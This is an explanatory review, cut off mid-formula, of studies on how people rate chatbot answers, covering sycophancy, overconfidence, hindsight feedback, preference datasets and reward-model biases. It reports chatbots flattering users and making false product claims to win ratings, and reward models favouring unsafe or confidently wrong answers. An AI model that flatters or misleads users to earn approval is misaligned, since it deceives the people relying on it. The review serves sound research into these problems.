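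In ordinary conversations, people often fail to recognise agreement as bias. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that people discussing divisive political issues with chatbots saw sycophantic ones as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. The second and third experiments had 1,019 and 1,183 participants, with roughly similar numbers of Democrats and Republicans, according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*. Cheng and colleagues found a milder version of the same failure. When participants described their chatbot in their own words, 7% of those with the sycophantic one mentioned its objectivity, as did 8% of those with the disapproving one.

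Whether users can see that a chatbot's agreement is automatic therefore seems to matter most. Participants in the three-way choice could see that one chatbot agreed with them more than the others did, but they had no evidence that its agreement was automatic, and most still preferred it. Knowing that an AI wrote the answer doesn't help much either. Cheng and colleagues found that people rated the same reply 0.64 points lower for quality when they believed it came from an AI rather than a person, but it influenced their view of the dispute just as much.

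One way to detect automatic agreement is to look up the correct answer. If a user suggests that Sydney is the capital of Australia and the assistant agrees, a quick search reveals the error. But no search can settle whether a user's sister overreacted to being left out of a party, and the user has told only one side of the story.

The stakes also differ. Someone who accepts a false answer in a quiz gets the question wrong, but in a quarrel much of the harm falls on the sister who doesn't get an apology, or on the user months later, so the rater has little reason to object at the time. This explanation is plausible but largely untested, because these experiments didn't vary the stakes while holding the question constant. The comparisons differed too. Carro compared a sycophantic assistant with a standard one, while Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot or reply with one that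 took the other side. Some of the difference in results may come from how unpleasant the alternative was.

### Must-be property or reverse property?

If people enjoy flattery, honesty may not be a must-be property. Suppose a Kano survey asked someone who had just described a quarrel, "How would you feel if the assistant told you that you were in the wrong?" and "How would you feel if it did not?" Answers of "I dislike it" and "I like it" would make honest criticism a reverse property. But people can sincerely want an honest assistant and still dislike a particular honest answer, so the same person might answer very differently about assistants in general. *Designed to Agree*, an online essay, mentions a survey in which respondents wanted chatbots to challenge and correct them more.

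One argument against the "reverse" label is that people seem to enjoy the approval because they believe it. Wanting to hear that you are right doesn't mean wanting to hear it when it is false. Someone who found out that the chatbot would have approved of anything might come to resent its approval. Honesty would then be a must-be property, and raters would be failing to notice its absence. In their preprint, Cheng and colleagues suggest that preferences may shift in this way, much as people lose trust in a friend whose praise turns out to be insincere. But they told participants about the chatbot's instructions only after collecting the ratings, so their experiments can't confirm this.

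By contrast, people in the studies by Hall and Hart and by Ibrahim and colleagues credited the challenging chatbot with teaching them more, or chose the sycophantic one without claiming that its advice was more useful. These results seem to fit the third explanation better, in which raters see the property and dislike it. They aren't conclusive, because a chatbot that always challenges the user isn't necessarily honest, and people may reasonably want sympathy before advice. But they do show that a failure to notice errors can't fully explain flattery's appeal.

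Both labels may be right for different questions. People seem to feel entitled to accuracy on facts they can check, but would rather avoid an unwelcome verdict on their own conduct. An average across topics could hide this difference. Suppose raters compare an honest answer with a flattering one in 100 pairs. In 70 pairs, the user asks a factual question that is easy to check, and the honest answer wins 80% of the time. In the other 30, the user describes a quarrel, and the honest answer wins 30% of the time. The honest answer wins 65 of the 100 comparisons overall, so honesty seems to have a positive weight. But a reward model also takes the prompt as input, so it can learn to add 1.39 points for honesty on factual questions and subtract 0.85 points for it in quarrels. Training would then encourage flattery in the conversations where users are least able to detect it.

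The two labels also call for different remedies. If raters would resent flattery but don't recognise it, a developer can show them that the assistant gives both sides of a quarrel the same approval. If they recognise it and like it anyway, more careful ratings will only measure that preference more precisely, so the developer would have to ask a different question, consult someone other than the user, or follow a rule that overrides the rating. Kinder wording alone is unlikely to solve the problem. When Cheng and colleagues rewrote the assistant's replies in the tone of a close friend, the warmer tone made no reliable difference to quality ratings.

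## How people rate an AI after a failure comes to light

In most of the experiments so far, participants rated answers before they were told which ones were false or flattering. If accuracy and calibration are must-be properties, people who learn the truth should rate an assistant much lower if it failed them, but only slightly higher if it didn't. Researchers have tested this by revealing the correct answer after each question or by asking for a second rating once people know how the advice turned out.

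### Confidently wrong answers and lost trust

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, had participants play a betting game with 60 questions. Each question came with a simulated AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know or look up the answers. Participants judged whether each AI answer was right and bet up to 10 cents that they were correct. They then learned whether the AI was right and how much they had won or lost. The AI was normally right 70% of the time and more confident when it was right. For some participants, after the tenth question, it gave a run of wrong answers with 70% to 100% confidence, then returned to normal.

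| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet on last 20 questions | Winnings from question 19 on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 207¢ |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 188¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 193¢ |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 158¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 147¢ |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 118¢ |

The drop in bets after a single confidently wrong answer could be due to chance. Five such answers lowered bets by almost a fifth, and bets had not recovered by the last 20 questions, even though the AI had been behaving normally for at least 25 questions. Additional errors did not lower bets further, but they made people worse at judging the AI, at least for a while.

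The game is a good test of how people react to poor calibration because participants could also bet that an answer was wrong. A low bet therefore shows that they distrusted the confidence figure, but not necessarily the answer. Participants also gave some credit for good calibration, since those who saw only normal answers soon bet more than they had at the start.

Other participants saw five right answers given with only 10% to 40% confidence. They cut their bets less than participants who saw confidently wrong answers, even though their later winnings were almost as low. They won 4.2 cents per question, compared with 4.0 for those who saw confidently wrong answers and 5.2 for those who saw neither. In the search-engine experiment by Kim and colleagues, by contrast, answers with first-person hedges got the lowest ratings. People may be more forgiving of doubt when they learn each time whether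 the confidence was justified, although a percentage in a betting game is also easier to use than "I'm not sure, but".

Distrust also spread to other subjects. When the AI was confidently wrong about only maths or only trivia, bets on the other subject fell by a little over half as much as bets on the subject it got wrong. If ratings of single answers work the same way, a user who has caught one bad error may mark down later answers that are sound. Pairwise comparisons would avoid this, because the distrust would affect both answers equally.

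### Do people overreact to a machine's mistakes?

Older research suggests that people judge machines more harshly than they judge themselves. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to predict business students' performance from their application data. Some participants first saw how a statistical model's predictions compared with the real results. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their bonus.

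Four experiments compared people who had seen a model's predictions with people who hadn't. Those who had seen them were less likely to choose the model. In three of the experiments, this was clearly true even of participants who had seen the model outperform the human forecaster. Confidence in the model averaged 2.5 to 2.6 out of 5 among people who had seen its predictions, compared with 3.0 to 3.2 among those who hadn't. Seeing their own predictions fail did not reliably lower participants' confidence in themselves, although their errors were larger than the model's.

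This aversion may be weaker with chatbots, because users can always edit an answer or ask again. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), the same researchers report that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

An experiment with a generative AI tool found a much milder reaction. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people in the US ten of the tool's attempts to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

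If participants expected the success rates they had seen, the chance was worth 45, 35 and 25 cents on average. That is a drop of 20 cents from the first group to the last, but bids fell by only 6 cents, so by this measure people underreacted to additional errors. The first error may have lowered bids more than the later ones did, but no group saw ten successes, so the study could not test this. Participants also had to write their own instructions for the tool, which may have made them doubt that they could match the success rate they had seen.

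Anthis and colleagues expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more than errors on hard ones. The same prediction follows from Kano's idea, since people are more likely to take success on an easy task for granted. The average bids were 23 and 25 cents, a difference that could be due to chance.

### No penalty without the right answer

In all of these experiments, participants saw the errors for what they were. To find out what happens when they don't, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students discuss five reasoning questions with GPT-4.5. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for a particular answer each time. In one of their experiments, it argued for the right answer to all of the first four questions or to none of them, and half the students learned the right answer after each conversation.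 The model then argued against an answer that the student had got right and felt very sure about. The table shows how often students gave in:

| The model's record on the first four questions | Students who learned the right answers | Students who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Students who didn't learn the right answers gave in to the model with the bad record at least as often as to the one with the good record. (The difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance.)

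Ratings were only slightly more sensitive. In two earlier experiments, students rated on a seven-point scale how likely they would be to follow the model's advice in real life. With feedback on the right answers, a model that was always right scored 4.1 and one that was always wrong scored 2.5. Without feedback, the scores were 4.5 and 3.9, a difference that again could be due to chance. Students without feedback suspected that the always-wrong model made more mistakes, but they thought it was wrong no more often than a model that had been wrong half the time.

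Jones and colleagues conclude that people start out trusting a chatbot and lose that trust when they see errors, rather than gaining trust as it proves itself. That pattern would fit a must-be property, and the two earlier experiments seem to support it. When students felt unsure about a question and had no feedback, about 90% gave in to the model, whatever its record. Learning that the model had always been right raised this to 95%, while learning that it had always been wrong lowered it to 61%.

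But a figure of 90% can hardly rise. In the experiment shown in the table, where fewer than half gave in without feedback, learning of a good record raised the figure by 29 points and learning of a bad one lowered it by 27. Each change has a margin of error of roughly 20 points, so a moderate asymmetry is still possible. Even so, students gave a lot of credit for accuracy once they had evidence of it, which they would not do if accuracy were purely a must-be property.

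### Ratings before and after the consequences

*RLHS* has the most direct test of timing. The researchers asked 200 people to shop for a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The shop's list left out the features, so participants had to ask a chatbot about them. They decided whether to buy something, then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product had the feature, and everyone rated their satisfaction again. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers counted returns as regret.

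Half the participants used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, given before the outcome of a purchase was known. The other half used one trained on hindsight feedback, given afterwards. The researchers also gave each purchase a goal score: −1 for a product without the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable one.

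| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average goal score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

Participants did not distinguish the two chatbots in their first ratings, but rated them about a point apart in their second. This strongly supports the first explanation, that raters don't see the failure. The participants cared a great deal about false product claims, but could not penalise them until they knew which claims were false.

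The averages also give a rough estimate of the asymmetry, if we assume that everyone who regretted a purchase lowered their rating by one fixed amount and everyone else raised theirs by another. The figures for both chatbots then imply a fall of about 2.1 points and a rise of about 0.6, so failure would have lowered ratings more than three times as much as success raised them. The scale could explain part of this difference, because someone who starts at 3.7 can fall by 2.7 points but rise by only 1.3. The estimate also ignores people who bought nothing and so learned nothing new.

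The researchers trained the chatbots on feedback from a larger AI model playing the customer. In one set of training runs, they scored satisfaction and goals on the same scale from −1 to 1. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback ended with a satisfaction score of 0.97 and a goal score of −0.71. With hindsight feedback, the scores were 0.41 and 0.18. The simulated customer seems to have been a reasonable substitute for people. Participants compared two shops in ten scenarios, and each time the majority preferred the same shop as the AI model did, although ten scenarios is a small test.

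The two kinds of training produced different answers when information was missing. In one example, the data did not specify whether the cheapest of three televisions could play 3D films. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback told the customer that all three could. The one trained on hindsight feedback said that 3D support wasn't specified for the cheapest model and recommended another.

Training on shopping conversations also affected other tasks. Average accuracy on one set of hallucination tests was 0.44 before this training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training on hindsight feedback.

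Hindsight feedback didn't remove every incentive to mislead. One chatbot trained this way told a customer that a $950 dishwasher was the only one with adjustable racks, when a $770 model had them too. The customer learned only that the purchase met the requirement, so the false claim would not have lowered the rating.

A change in rating doesn't always reflect a bad outcome. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tests an interface for exposing manipulation by AI models. Participants rated the same AI advice before and after a debriefing. In the control group of 250 people, ratings fell by 0.98 points for accuracy but only 0.66 for helpfulness. Some people may still have found the advice useful after losing faith in its accuracy, which would fit the second explanation, that raters notice a failure but give it little weight. They may also have guessed from the debriefing that the researchers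 expected lower ratings.

Evidence from everyday use is sparse. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, gave eight people a browser extension that prompted them to rate their conversations with chatbots. It prompted them again when they opened an email that seemed related, about 44 hours later on average. Trust fell in 32 of the 71 conversations that received both ratings and rose in 8. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, and a colleague pointed out that it had been repealed.

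However, some of the decline in trust may reflect a general tendency to give lower ratings the second time. Ratings of clarity fell in 29 conversations and rose in none, although discovering an error shouldn't usually make an answer less clear. The emails were also only a rough sign that the person had acted on the advice.

### Forgiving the error, or never finding it

Many people who know about hallucinations continue to trust chatbots. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said their experiences with hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a minor drop and 31% a significant loss. Only two participants said they used the tools less. Several compared chatbots' mistakes to human mistakes. Others trusted chatbots in general but were more careful when a decision mattered.

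An assistant can also win back trust by admitting a mistake. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) reports that when a social chatbot corrected its own error, people took this as a sign of honesty, although some did not fully regain their trust. Some participants instead came to see the chatbot's earlier friendliness as manipulation. The favorable reactions suggest that people can reward honesty when they see it.

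Users can respond to a failure only if they notice it. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people who spotted an error in an AI's reasoning trusted it much less, while those who missed the error trusted it almost as much as if there had been none. People who agreed with the AI's conclusion were less likely to spot errors, so some of those who found one may already have been sceptical.

A wrong fact is the easiest failure to discover, because a search or a knowledgeable colleague can reveal it. Harm from bad advice is harder to trace to its source. Jones and colleagues point out that outcomes such as failed job applications have many causes and may come long after the advice. Someone who loses money on an investment that a chatbot recommended can blame the market. If the harm falls on another person, the user may never hear of it.

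Overconfidence is even harder to detect, because one wrong answer isn't enough to show it. Suppose an assistant sounds 90% sure of its answers but is right only 70% of the time. A user who checked ten answers would find at least three errors about 62% of the time, compared with 7% if the assistant really were right 90% of the time. Ten checks would often be enough to raise suspicion, but a user who checks one answer in ten would need about 100 conversations to make them.

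The benefits of a correct refusal, by contrast, stay hidden. A user who accepts "I don't know" never sees the false answer the assistant would otherwise have given. Hindsight ratings would help only if someone showed the user that answer and what would have happened if they had relied on it.

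## What existing preference datasets reward and penalise

Most of the experiments so far used answers that researchers had written or altered for a test. Developers train reward models on much larger collections of votes on ordinary answers, and several of these collections are public. Analysts can use these votes to estimate how much weight raters gave to expressions of doubt, refusals or flattery, even if nobody asked the raters about them.

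The usual method is a regression based on the Bradley–Terry formula. Analysts describe each answer by a list of features, take the difference between the two answers in a pair, and look for the weights that best predict the votes:

log-odds that A wins = w₁ × (difference in feature 1) + w₂ × (difference in feature 2) + …

Suppose flattery has a weight of 0.3, and answer A flatters the user while answer B doesn't. If the answers are otherwise alike, raters should choose A 57% of the time. Analysts can list the features themselves, but then they miss any they didn't think to look for. More recently, they have used programs to discover the features.

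### Early votes on Chatbot Arena

*Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses about 5,200 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public website (later renamed LMArena) where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. GPT-4-Turbo scored the answers on the researchers' own list of 29 properties, such as friendliness, harmlessness and how far an answer admitted its limits. It also counted errors and sorted them by severity. The researchers asked 32 AI models, including GPT-4-Turbo, to judge the same pairs.

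The table shows how often each judge would pick the answer with fewer errors of a given kind if the two answers were otherwise equal:

| Judge | Fewer minor errors | Fewer moderate errors | Fewer severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 49% | 52% | 63% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 50% | 58% | 76% |
| Highest of the other 31 AI models | 51% | 56% | 65% |

Li and colleagues conclude that people are less sensitive to errors than advanced AI models. But GPT-4-Turbo had an advantage because it judged the same answers in which it had determined what counted as an error. The other models did little better than people. We also can't tell from the votes whether people missed the severe errors or noticed and forgave them.

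The paper ranks the properties within nine groups of prompts, and admitting limits was among people's three least favoured properties in every group. In the 388 prompts where the user expressed an opinion, supporting that opinion was the most favoured property. People gave little credit for correcting mistakes in the prompt.

Harmlessness was among the bottom three in seven of the nine groups, including requests for everyday advice, where few answers are likely to be harmful. The researchers' statistical method keeps each weight close to zero unless the votes provide evidence to move it. A property that rarely differs between two answers therefore ends up near 50%, whether or not people care about it. The votes are also from 2023, when chatbots were much weaker, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

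### Features discovered by a program

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, learned features from the data rather than choosing them in advance. They turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learned to rebuild these differences from 32 features, using only about four for each pair. An AI model described each feature in words, such as "refuses user's request", based on five pairs in which it was strong. A second model checked each description against 300 other pairs, and the researchers dropped those that failed. They then estimated how each feature affected the votes, allowing for differences in answer length.

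They applied this to seven datasets: LMArena, HH-RLHF, PRISM, Community Alignment, PKU-SafeRLHF, the Tulu 3 mixture and a collection of Reddit comments. Some of the clearest results were:

| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual roleplay or descriptions | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 |
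| HH-RLHF | Expresses doubt or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 |
| Community Alignment | Takes an optimistic view and leaves out criticism | +12 |

The change compares pairs where the first answer has the feature with pairs where the second does. A figure of −31 therefore means roughly that refusals win 34% or 35% of votes, not 19%.

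Refusing was the most heavily penalised feature on LMArena, but raters in HH-RLHF favoured refusing violent and illegal requests. Different instructions probably explain part of this difference, since HH-RLHF raters judged some pairs specifically on harmlessness, while LMArena visitors vote on whatever grounds they like. Movva and colleagues warn that developers who mix such datasets may be training on contradictory signals.

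Over-refusal doesn't fully explain the LMArena result. When the researchers read the pairs with the strongest refusal feature, they found correct refusals of toxic requests, often paired with an unsafe answer, and voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe response. The preference for sexual content also remained after they removed every pair with an explicit refusal, so some voters seem to have wanted the content itself and, by their own standards, did not undervalue safety.

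An earlier study, published by Pasch in 2025, found an even larger penalty. In about 50,000 Chatbot Arena votes, answers won 36% of the time overall but only 8% of the time when they refused on ethical grounds, according to Kireyev (2026) in *RAW*. Kireyev points out that the study did not adjust for other differences between the answers or prompts. The two estimates also cover different things. The feature Movva and colleagues found was active in 16% of LMArena pairs, but only 8.8% contained an explicit refusal, so it must include milder forms of unhelpfulness that voters probably minded less.

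### Reversing the unsafe votes

Movva and colleagues then tested a simple fix. They took up to 1,000 LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and swapped the labels so that the refusal won. They trained one small reward model on the original votes and others on the altered ones, and tested them on the public benchmark RewardBench 2. Accuracy on its safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%. This is the 37% gain in the paper's summary, measured in percentage points. Accuracy on other skills, such as mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the margin of error.

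The first figure is well below chance, which means the reward model learned from the original votes to favour unsafe answers. The second figure is a large improvement for so few changes, but the repaired model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. The researchers didn't train an assistant with it.

The same repair also changed the public ranking of models that LMArena votes determine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 rating points, enough to raise its expected win rate against a previously equal model from 50% to 66%. Of the 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 points.

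The program can find the pairs, but people have to decide whether the voters were wrong about them. That is fairly easy for toxic requests and much harder for expressions of doubt, because someone has to know which doubts were justified. *Relying on the Unreliable* considers swapping labels in this way to reduce overconfidence, but warns that it could introduce biases that nobody has noticed yet.

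### Doubt and citations

*Relying on the Unreliable* also reports that the people who rated public RLHF datasets were biased against uncertain language. The HH-RLHF result above fits this, but the feature there combines expressing doubt with dodging the question, and a rater who wants an answer has good reason to mark down dodging. The pattern is weaker in other datasets. In Community Alignment, saying that the answer depends on the user's preferences and circumstances changed the win rate by only one point. In PRISM, where people discussed subjects such as abortion and religion, raters disliked both answers that took a firm side and answers that refused to engage. They seem to have wanted a balanced discussion rather than certainty.

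Citations are a cleaner test of whether people check what they are told, because anyone can open the link. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu et al., 2025) collected 12,652 votes on answers from AI models that search the web, and answers with more citations did better. For about 800 conversations, an AI model then read the cited pages and judged whether each supported the claim attached to it. Citations that supported the claim had a weight of 0.285 in predicting votes, and irrelevant ones had a weight of 0.273. One extra unit of either, on the study's normalised scale, would raise an even chance of winning to 57%.

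The obvious explanation is that voters didn't open the links, so an irrelevant citation looked as good as a relevant one. This matches the first explanation, that raters don't see the failure, although here they could have seen it by clicking. Miroyan and colleagues stress that the result is only a correlation. Answers with many irrelevant citations may also have been better in ways that nobody measured.

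### Where people and AI judges disagree

If voters overlook errors and dislike refusals, a developer might prefer to have an AI model do the judging. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) compared people's votes on 27,734 response pairs from LMArena, PRISM and Community Alignment with the choices of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. It used much the same method as Movva and colleagues. People and AI judges agreed on roughly 70% of pairs.

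The AI judges were slightly harsher than people on answers that complied with harmful requests. Complying with an inappropriate or harmful request scored about six points lower with GPT-5.1 and Claude than with people. For requests that were only potentially sensitive, Claude differed from people by about four points, and the other two judges hardly differed. These gaps are small compared with the 31-point penalty for refusals on LMArena. Claude was also the only judge to penalise answers that expressed a personal stance without mentioning the limitations of AI.

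AI judges can also favour flattery more than people do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared answers to 100 prompts that expressed an opinion with more flattering versions of the same answers. People chose the flattering version about half the time, while GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. The flattery was crude, such as "just as your insightful question suggests", so people might have been less resistant to subtler flattery.

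### Evidence that people reward substance

The largest recent study of votes gives a more favourable picture of raters. In HUMAINE, a project run by Prolific, a company that recruits people for paid research, members of the public in the UK and US talk to two unnamed models about a subject of their choice, compare them on four dimensions and pick an overall winner. By June 2026 it had collected 50,769 votes with a clear winner. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* divides some of these into "taste wins", in which the more effective answer won without being longer or more flattering, and "cheap wins", in which a less effective answer that was padded or flattering won. Taste wins were 2.49 times as common as cheap wins.

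An AI model scored how effective and how flattering the answers were, so a convincing false answer could count as substance. The ratio also leaves out most votes. Prolific reports that the share of contests decided on surface appeal has risen from 6.6% towards 9%, while the lead of taste wins over cheap wins has shrunk from about 10 points to 6. If contests decided on surface appeal are the same as cheap wins, the two groups make up only about a quarter of votes, and the ratio has fallen to about 1.7 to 1. Prolific attributes this to models becoming more alike in substance, so that style decides more votes.

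Flattery also had a positive weight of its own. Across all votes, the more sycophantic answer had 1.33 times the odds of winning. Part of this came from differences between models that had nothing to do with the particular answer, and after allowing for how strong each model was overall, the figure fell to 1.12. The next table gives the estimates with that allowance, for an advantage of one standard deviation in each feature:

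| Feature | Odds ratio | Weight in log-odds | Win rate if all else is equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieving the user's goal | 1.28 | +0.25 | 56% |
| Fitting the user's situation | 1.21 | +0.19 | 55% |
| Sycophancy | 1.12 | +0.11 | 53% |
| Length | 0.96 | −0.04 | 49% |
| Calibration | 0.91 | −0.09 | 48% |

The estimate for calibration is about the most direct evidence from votes on whether raters undervalue it. Better calibrated answers lost slightly more often than they won, so the weight is negative but small. However, an AI model reading a conversation can judge only whether the hedges look appropriate, not how often such answers are right.

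Prolific warns that a model trained on the pooled votes would learn a reward for sycophancy more than twice its real size. Yet Prolific's ranking of models barely changed when it removed the effects of flattery, length and unfounded confidence (the correlation between the two rankings was 0.99). A bias can therefore push every model in the same direction without showing up in a leaderboard, which only compares models with each other.

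### A trust rating that usually ends in a tie

One of HUMAINE's four dimensions is "Trust, Ethics & Safety", which covers reliability and transparency as well as safe conduct. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) analysed an earlier stage of the project with 23,404 participants and 28 models. Participants declared a tie on this dimension 65% of the time, compared with 10% for the overall winner. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow suggest that the models may have become equally safe, or that safety rarely comes up in open-ended conversations. About 72% of the conversations were simple searches for information.

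The earlier arithmetic implies a high tie rate for a rare failure, because a tie is correct whenever neither answer contains the failure. But a rater who misses an invented fact will also declare a tie, so the 65% tie rate includes both pairs that didn't differ and pairs whose differences raters missed.

The dimensions can also show how often people notice a fault and discount it. Prolific found that in about 17% of votes with a clear winner, the rater preferred one answer overall but rated the other better on at least one dimension. Cases that involved trust were concentrated in subjects such as health, law and relationships. This seems to limit how much the second explanation can account for, because raters judged the losing answer more trustworthy in fewer than 17% of these votes. However, one general impression accounts for 65% of the variation in the five ratings. Some raters probably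 decided which answer they liked and then rated it as more trustworthy too, which would hide the trade-off.

Prolific calls trustworthiness "table stakes", meaning that models need it to compete but don't win by having more of it. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, scored at the top for trustworthiness in the AI scoring but finished in the bottom half of people's preferences. Trustworthiness therefore sounds much like a must-be property. But the same pattern would appear if all the leading models were about equally trustworthy, because a property that hardly varies can't distinguish them, however much people value it.

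### Biases that appear after the rating

Some of a reward model's errors don't come from raters. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested five features that can make an answer look better than it is: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. For each feature, they made 100 pairs of answers in which one answer had more of the feature and the two were otherwise as similar as possible. Three people and four reward models trained on the same public collection of preference data judged each pair.

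On average, more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and at +0.36 with a reward model's, so people mildly disliked these features while the reward model clearly favoured them. The disagreement was worst for jargon and vagueness, where reward models chose differently from the majority of people in more than half of the pairs. Vagueness matters for honesty because an answer with little content is hard to prove wrong.

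The training data offers a partial explanation. When only one answer in a pair used jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time. A reward model can turn this slight preference into a strong one, especially if jargon tends to appear in answers that are good for other reasons. However, different people judged the new pairs and the original data, so some of the gap may be a difference between the two groups of raters. The rewritten answers also made each feature easier to notice than it usually is.

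Sycophancy was a partial exception. The reward models chose the flattering version slightly less often than people did, so there is no sign that training amplified a preference for flattery.

To correct this, Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the losing answer had been rewritten to contain more of the unwanted feature. The reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on a general benchmark barely changed. For sycophancy, disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the models now penalised flattery more than people did. The researchers treat this as overcorrection, but a developer whose rules forbid flattery could equally consider it a success.

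Reward models also penalise expressions of doubt. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that every reward model tested preferred a wrong answer stated directly to a hedged one, although the hedged answer is better calibrated. When the correct answer contained a hedge, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. A correction to the models' internal workings reduced the bias, and the corrected models' preference for hedged answers depended partly on their actual uncertainty. Without human ratings of the same answers, nobody can tell how much of this bias came from the raters.

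### Raters who contradict themselves

All of these analyses assume that a vote expresses a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many votes don't, and they tested this by looking for people who had rated nearly the same thing more than once. In PRISM, one person gave the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, one person gave 100 out of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rewording of it.

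In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. This suggests that such errors are not random, so they would not mostly cancel out in a large sample. Dropping the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Careless or undecided raters could therefore make harmful requests look more acceptable and refusing them look less valuable.

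The scale may explain part of this pattern. Someone who gives nearly every prompt a score close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so consistent raters would tend to be severe. Removing raters from a panel, whoever they are, will also change some close verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters this way would produce a better reward model.

### What the votes leave out

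A preference dataset can only show how people respond to differences between the answers it pairs. Movva and colleagues therefore distinguish the preferences that a dataset can measure from those its raters express. PRISM and Community Alignment both asked people to start conversations about values. But PRISM's answers came from 21 models and often differed in whether they engaged with the question, while Community Alignment's came from one model told to produce varied opinions. As a result, PRISM can show how people feel about evasive answers, but Community Alignment mostly can't. Similarly, a dataset can't show what people think of hedging if both answers in every pair sound equally confident.

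We also learn little about factual accuracy from this method. Movva and colleagues, like Wedgwood and colleagues, removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because correctness might dominate the votes on them and partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether a statement is true. The low weights for honesty in their results come from conversations about opinions, advice and creative work. People may well care more about accuracy when they ask for a fact.

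Features that occur together are also hard to separate. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower, although 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The examples suggest that raters objected to sustainability being raised in answers to questions about something else, not to sustainability itself. A penalty for expressing doubt could have a similar cause if models tend to hedge unnecessarily. The statistical method would give a feature the same negative weight whether raters disliked the feature itself or only its unnecessary use.

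Voters on LMArena and in HUMAINE also write their own prompts, so refusals of toxic requests are judged mostly by the people who made those requests. Their votes don't show how anyone else would judge the same refusal. Voters may also avoid or choose subjects on which they couldn't spot a mistake, and nobody knows which they did. In a check of 100 votes from Search Arena, three experts agreed with the user 68% of the time when neither called a tie, compared with 50% expected by chance. Miroyan and colleagues reasonably answer that only the user knows what the prompt was for. But the experts may have seen errors that the user missed, and we can't tell from the votes alone who was right.

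## What happens when models are trained on the ratings

In public votes, raters' biases mostly look small, and flattery or a confident tone might win only a few extra comparisons in a hundred. A model trained on those votes can end up with a much larger bias, because training pushes it toward the answers that score highest, including those that the reward model overrates, rather than matching how often raters chose each kind of answer.

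### How a small bias grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain this growth mathematically. If RLHF finds the exact solution to its objective, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

old probability × exp(score / β)

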